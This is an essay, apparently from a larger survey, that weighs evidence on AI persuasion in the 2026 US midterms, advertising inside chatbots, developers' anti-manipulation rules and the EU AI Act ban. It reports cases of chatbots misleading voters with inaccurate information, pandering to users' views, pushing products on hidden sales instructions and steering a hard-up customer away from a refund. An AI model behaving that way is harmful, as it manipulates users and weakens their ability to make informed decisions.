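If chatbots persuade better than experts, their influence should be visible by now. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that it is not, using the American midterm elections of November 2026 as the main test. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans spent about 90 per cent of this and lost badly. If the advertisements had changed minds late in the campaign, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, but in key races the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points.

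A few campaigns also had chatbots canvass voters by text message. One reported that 1.7 per cent of the voters it contacted responded, and that 10 to 20 per cent of those stayed in touch with the chatbot for an hour or more. That is 17 to 34 of every 10,000 voters contacted.

According to Tadepalli, foreign propaganda has been no more successful. OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations that used its models described five, none of which scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Many used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

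Tadepalli's explanation is that experiments provide the persuader with an audience. Participants have agreed to pay attention, treat the AI as trustworthy by default and probably don't hold their views very strongly, whereas a real canvasser has to stop people from shutting the door. Simon likewise argues that getting people's attention is difficult and that changing an opinion they already hold is harder still. Simon also cites an estimate that persuading a voter by chatbot costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. Linch puts current AI somewhere between an average person and an average professional at persuasion in the broadest sense, and gives more weight to the lack of visible effects than to the experiments. *Don't panic yet*, an earlier essay on the elections of 2023 and 2024, concluded that AI mattered far less than older problems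 such as politicians' willingness to lie.

The Zurich experiment fits this explanation. The AI was persuasive outside the laboratory, but the forum's members had asked strangers to change their minds.

Tadepalli's evidence has weaknesses. AI-generated advertisements are static messages, so their failure is weak evidence about conversation. The comparison with the polls could detect only persuasion in the last days, because the polls would already have reflected any earlier change. Pollsters also miss by several points for reasons unrelated to AI. OpenAI's first report dates from 2024, when the models were much weaker.

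### Too small, too ordinary or too early

One reply to Tadepalli is that nobody has yet tried conversational persuasion on a scale that could affect an election. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes AI canvassing as still experimental and reports 3 million texts and 35,000 conversations. In the American election experiment, the pro-Harris chatbot gained one extra stated vote for every 47 conversations. Even if all 35,000 conversations worked as well as those in the experiment, they would yield about 745 votes, or perhaps 250 after a month if a third of the effect lasted. No poll could detect a change that small.

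The response rate matters more than the scale. By the estimate given earlier, conversations beat an advertisement only if about 26 people complete one for every 100 who would have seen the advertisement. A response rate of 1.7 per cent is far below that, although text messages are cheap enough that a campaign might accept it.

NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) reports that bots trained to sound like candidates also record what each voter wants, and that campaigns use the records to shape later messages. The few people who reply help campaigns build voter profiles even if the bot doesn't persuade them. Survey profiles have added little to persuasion in experiments, so the records may be more useful for choosing which issues to campaign on than for persuading individual voters.

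Chatbots may influence users' preferences through ordinary use. People who consult a chatbot have already given it their attention, so getting that attention is not an obstacle. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. He told it his principles and it compared the candidates against them. According to Pew Research Center figures cited by NPR, about half of American adults use chatbots, and 42 per cent of those users look for information with them. That is about a fifth of all adults.

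If chatbots moved every one of those people 2 points towards the same party, the average shift across all adults would be about 0.4 points, a tenth of the polling error that Tadepalli mentions. If different chatbots leaned different ways, or each leaned towards its user as in *AI Pandering*, the average might not change even if many individuals' views did. Tadepalli excluded this sort of influence in order to test the direct persuasion that experiments measure.

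Some influence of this kind surely exists, if only through mistakes. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports an audit of seven chatbots and AI search tools by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October 2026, 13.9 per cent of their answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9 per cent contained errors that could have led someone to miss a deadline or a required step. Claude, for example, gave registration deadlines for a Michigan election that were later than the real ones. Anthropic objected that the auditors had partly used a developer interface that may lack some of Claude's safeguards. The auditors replied that they had compared it with the public website and found similar results. Some chatbots also gave people lists of candidates to vote for.

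Candidates have noticed that voters are turning to chatbots for information. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) describes a candidate for a transport board in the Denver area who found that chatbots did not recognise his race as a real one. He created profiles of himself and his opponents on Ballotpedia, an election website, to give chatbots a source to draw on. A campaign that shapes a chatbot's sources can reach people who would never answer its text messages, without talking to them itself.

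These replies show that chatbots could have a modest influence without anybody noticing. They do not support the more dramatic fear that chatbots decide elections, because an effect too small to find in an election result did not decide the election. Tadepalli is right that experiments with a captive audience are a poor guide to what a campaign can achieve today. A campaign could get much better evidence by having a chatbot text a random half of its target voters, then checking the public records of who voted. This would measure the effect on turnout, but not on the choice of candidate.

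### Advertising inside chatbots

Companies can also use chatbots to sell things to the people already using them. In January 2026, OpenAI said it would put advertisements in the free and cheapest versions of ChatGPT (reported in thezvi's newsletter, *AI #152*). It promised to label them, keep them separate from ChatGPT's answers and not let them influence those answers. Anthropic attacked the plan in a Super Bowl campaign (Marketing Brew's *How do you advertise AI to an increasingly skeptical public?* interviewed the agency that made it).

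If it keeps that promise, the advertisements are a form of microtargeting, with fixed messages placed beside the conversation instead of inside it. In the experiments on hidden sales instructions, the assistant itself recommended what a business wanted to sell, which is more intrusive. Users could find it hard to tell which is happening, because a single conversation doesn't show what the chatbot would have recommended without the advertiser. An auditor could put the same questions to versions with and without advertisements and compare the recommendations.

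Advertising may also change what a developer trains for. A company paid for each advertisement shown benefits from longer and more frequent conversations, even if advertisers have no influence over the answers. This is the incentive described in the theory of long horizons, where a system can gain by making its users want to return. There is no public evidence yet on whether advertising has changed how ChatGPT behaves or what its users buy.

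### Developers' rules and the European ban

Developers have published rules against manipulation. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a document on model behaviour, prohibited its models from steering users in pursuit of an agenda of their own, including by selective emphasis. It also prohibited them from helping anyone manipulate the political views of specific individuals or groups. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude allows Claude to influence people only by legitimate means such as evidence and sound argument, and not by exploiting psychological weaknesses. It also says that if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong.

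The rules do appear in conversations. ChatGPT told Johnson that it shouldn't try to manipulate his political views or tell him how to vote, and OpenAI referred NPR to a page saying the company monitors its models for bias to keep ChatGPT politically neutral. *AI Pandering* suggests that ChatGPT is not always neutral. A chatbot that agrees with everyone gives a conservative and a liberal different impressions of the same facts, even if it favours neither side. Sharma and colleagues' records also contain conversations that are hard to reconcile with Anthropic's later constitution.

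Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to cause harm. The ban applies only if the technique is meant to materially distort people's behaviour, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Article 5 also bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, again where significant harm is likely. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

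Much of the behaviour described in this literature would probably fall outside the ban. A chatbot that uses accurate facts to persuade someone to support a policy has not impaired their judgement. The assistant that steered a hard-up airline customer from a $420 refund to a $150 voucher exploited the customer's economic situation, which is close to what the companion rule describes. But a court might not consider a $270 loss significant harm. The Act's preamble also says that ordinary advertising is not manipulative in itself if it complies with other laws.

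Sycophancy learned from users' ratings is a harder case. The ban can apply even if a company did not intend to distort anyone's behaviour. But the technique must also be deceptive, subliminal or "purposefully" manipulative, and lawyers could dispute whether sycophancy that nobody intended counts as purposeful.

No published audit appears to have tested whether a chatbot complies with Article 5. Such an audit would be difficult because the ban depends on what happens to people as well as on what the chatbot writes. Audits with simulated users can find deceptive techniques, but showing that people made decisions they would not otherwise have made requires a comparison group. Auditors would then have to follow those people long enough to see whether the decisions harmed them.
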